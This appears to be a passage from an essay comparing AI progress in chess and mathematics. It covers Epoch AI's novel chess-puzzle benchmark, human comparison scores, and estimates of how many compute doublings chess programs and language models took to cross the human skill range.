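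Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests whether models have simply memorized positions. Its 100 puzzles each have a single best move and come from computer games that began with six random moves by each side. They appear in no other source, and the set leaves out most obvious captures. When Epoch published the benchmark in December, the best model solved just under 40%. A player who picked one of 30 legal moves at random would solve about 3%, so the models had learned something about chess that applies to new positions.

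Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. Those rated 2,400 and 2,035 each solved 75%, one rated 2,265 solved 50%, one rated 1,700 solved 47%, and one with an online rating of 2,000 solved 40%. With so few puzzles, chance could easily change a player's score by ten percentage points. Their puzzles were also slightly harder than average, since AI models scored 5.4 points lower on them than on the full set. The best models of late 2025 therefore seem to have been somewhat below ordinary tournament players, which roughly matches the Lichess-based ratings.

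Testing a model on new puzzles rules out memorized positions as the explanation for its performance, but it doesn't rule out chess training. A person who has studied thousands of games also plays well in positions he has never seen. To separate the effect of general ability from that of chess training, developers would need to vary pre-training and keep fine-tuning on chess constant. Public leaderboards can't separate the two, because developers change a model's general training and its chess data at the same time.

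### Comparing the crossing times

General models have crossed the human range in mathematics several times faster than chess programs crossed it in chess. Even with GPT-3 as the starting point, they took about six and a half years, compared with 49 for chess programs. At chess, language models have taken about three years to get most of the way from beginner to master, but they are still far from the best humans.

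| AI | Range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Beginner to above the best human | 49 years |
| Language models at chess | Below beginner to near master | Less than 4 years, still incomplete |
| Language models at mathematics | Village idiot to open problems | 1.4 to 6.5 years |
| General models at every kind of work | Village idiot to Einstein | No agreed start or end |

We can't tell from years alone whether the human range is narrower in mathematics than in chess, because developers have spent far more on language models than anyone spent on chess programs, and computing power for training has grown much faster. If the computing power behind the best language models quadruples every year, it doubles twice a year, so a crossing of two to six and a half years takes four to 13 doublings. Chess programs took about 27 doublings to gain 2,000 points. Measured in doublings, the crossing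 in mathematics would still be faster, but by a factor of two to seven instead of the eight to 25 measured in years. This calculation attributes all the progress to computing power, although better algorithms and data also contributed.

Language models also started with an advantage that early chess programs lacked. People had already written down most of what they know, and a model can learn from that instead of rediscovering it. This could shorten the crossing in subjects with a large literature but make little difference in work that people learn mainly by doing. Mathematics is especially favourable because it has a large literature and a computer can check its answers. A short crossing there is weak evidence about how long AI will take in management or politics, where experts may need years to find out whether a decision was right.
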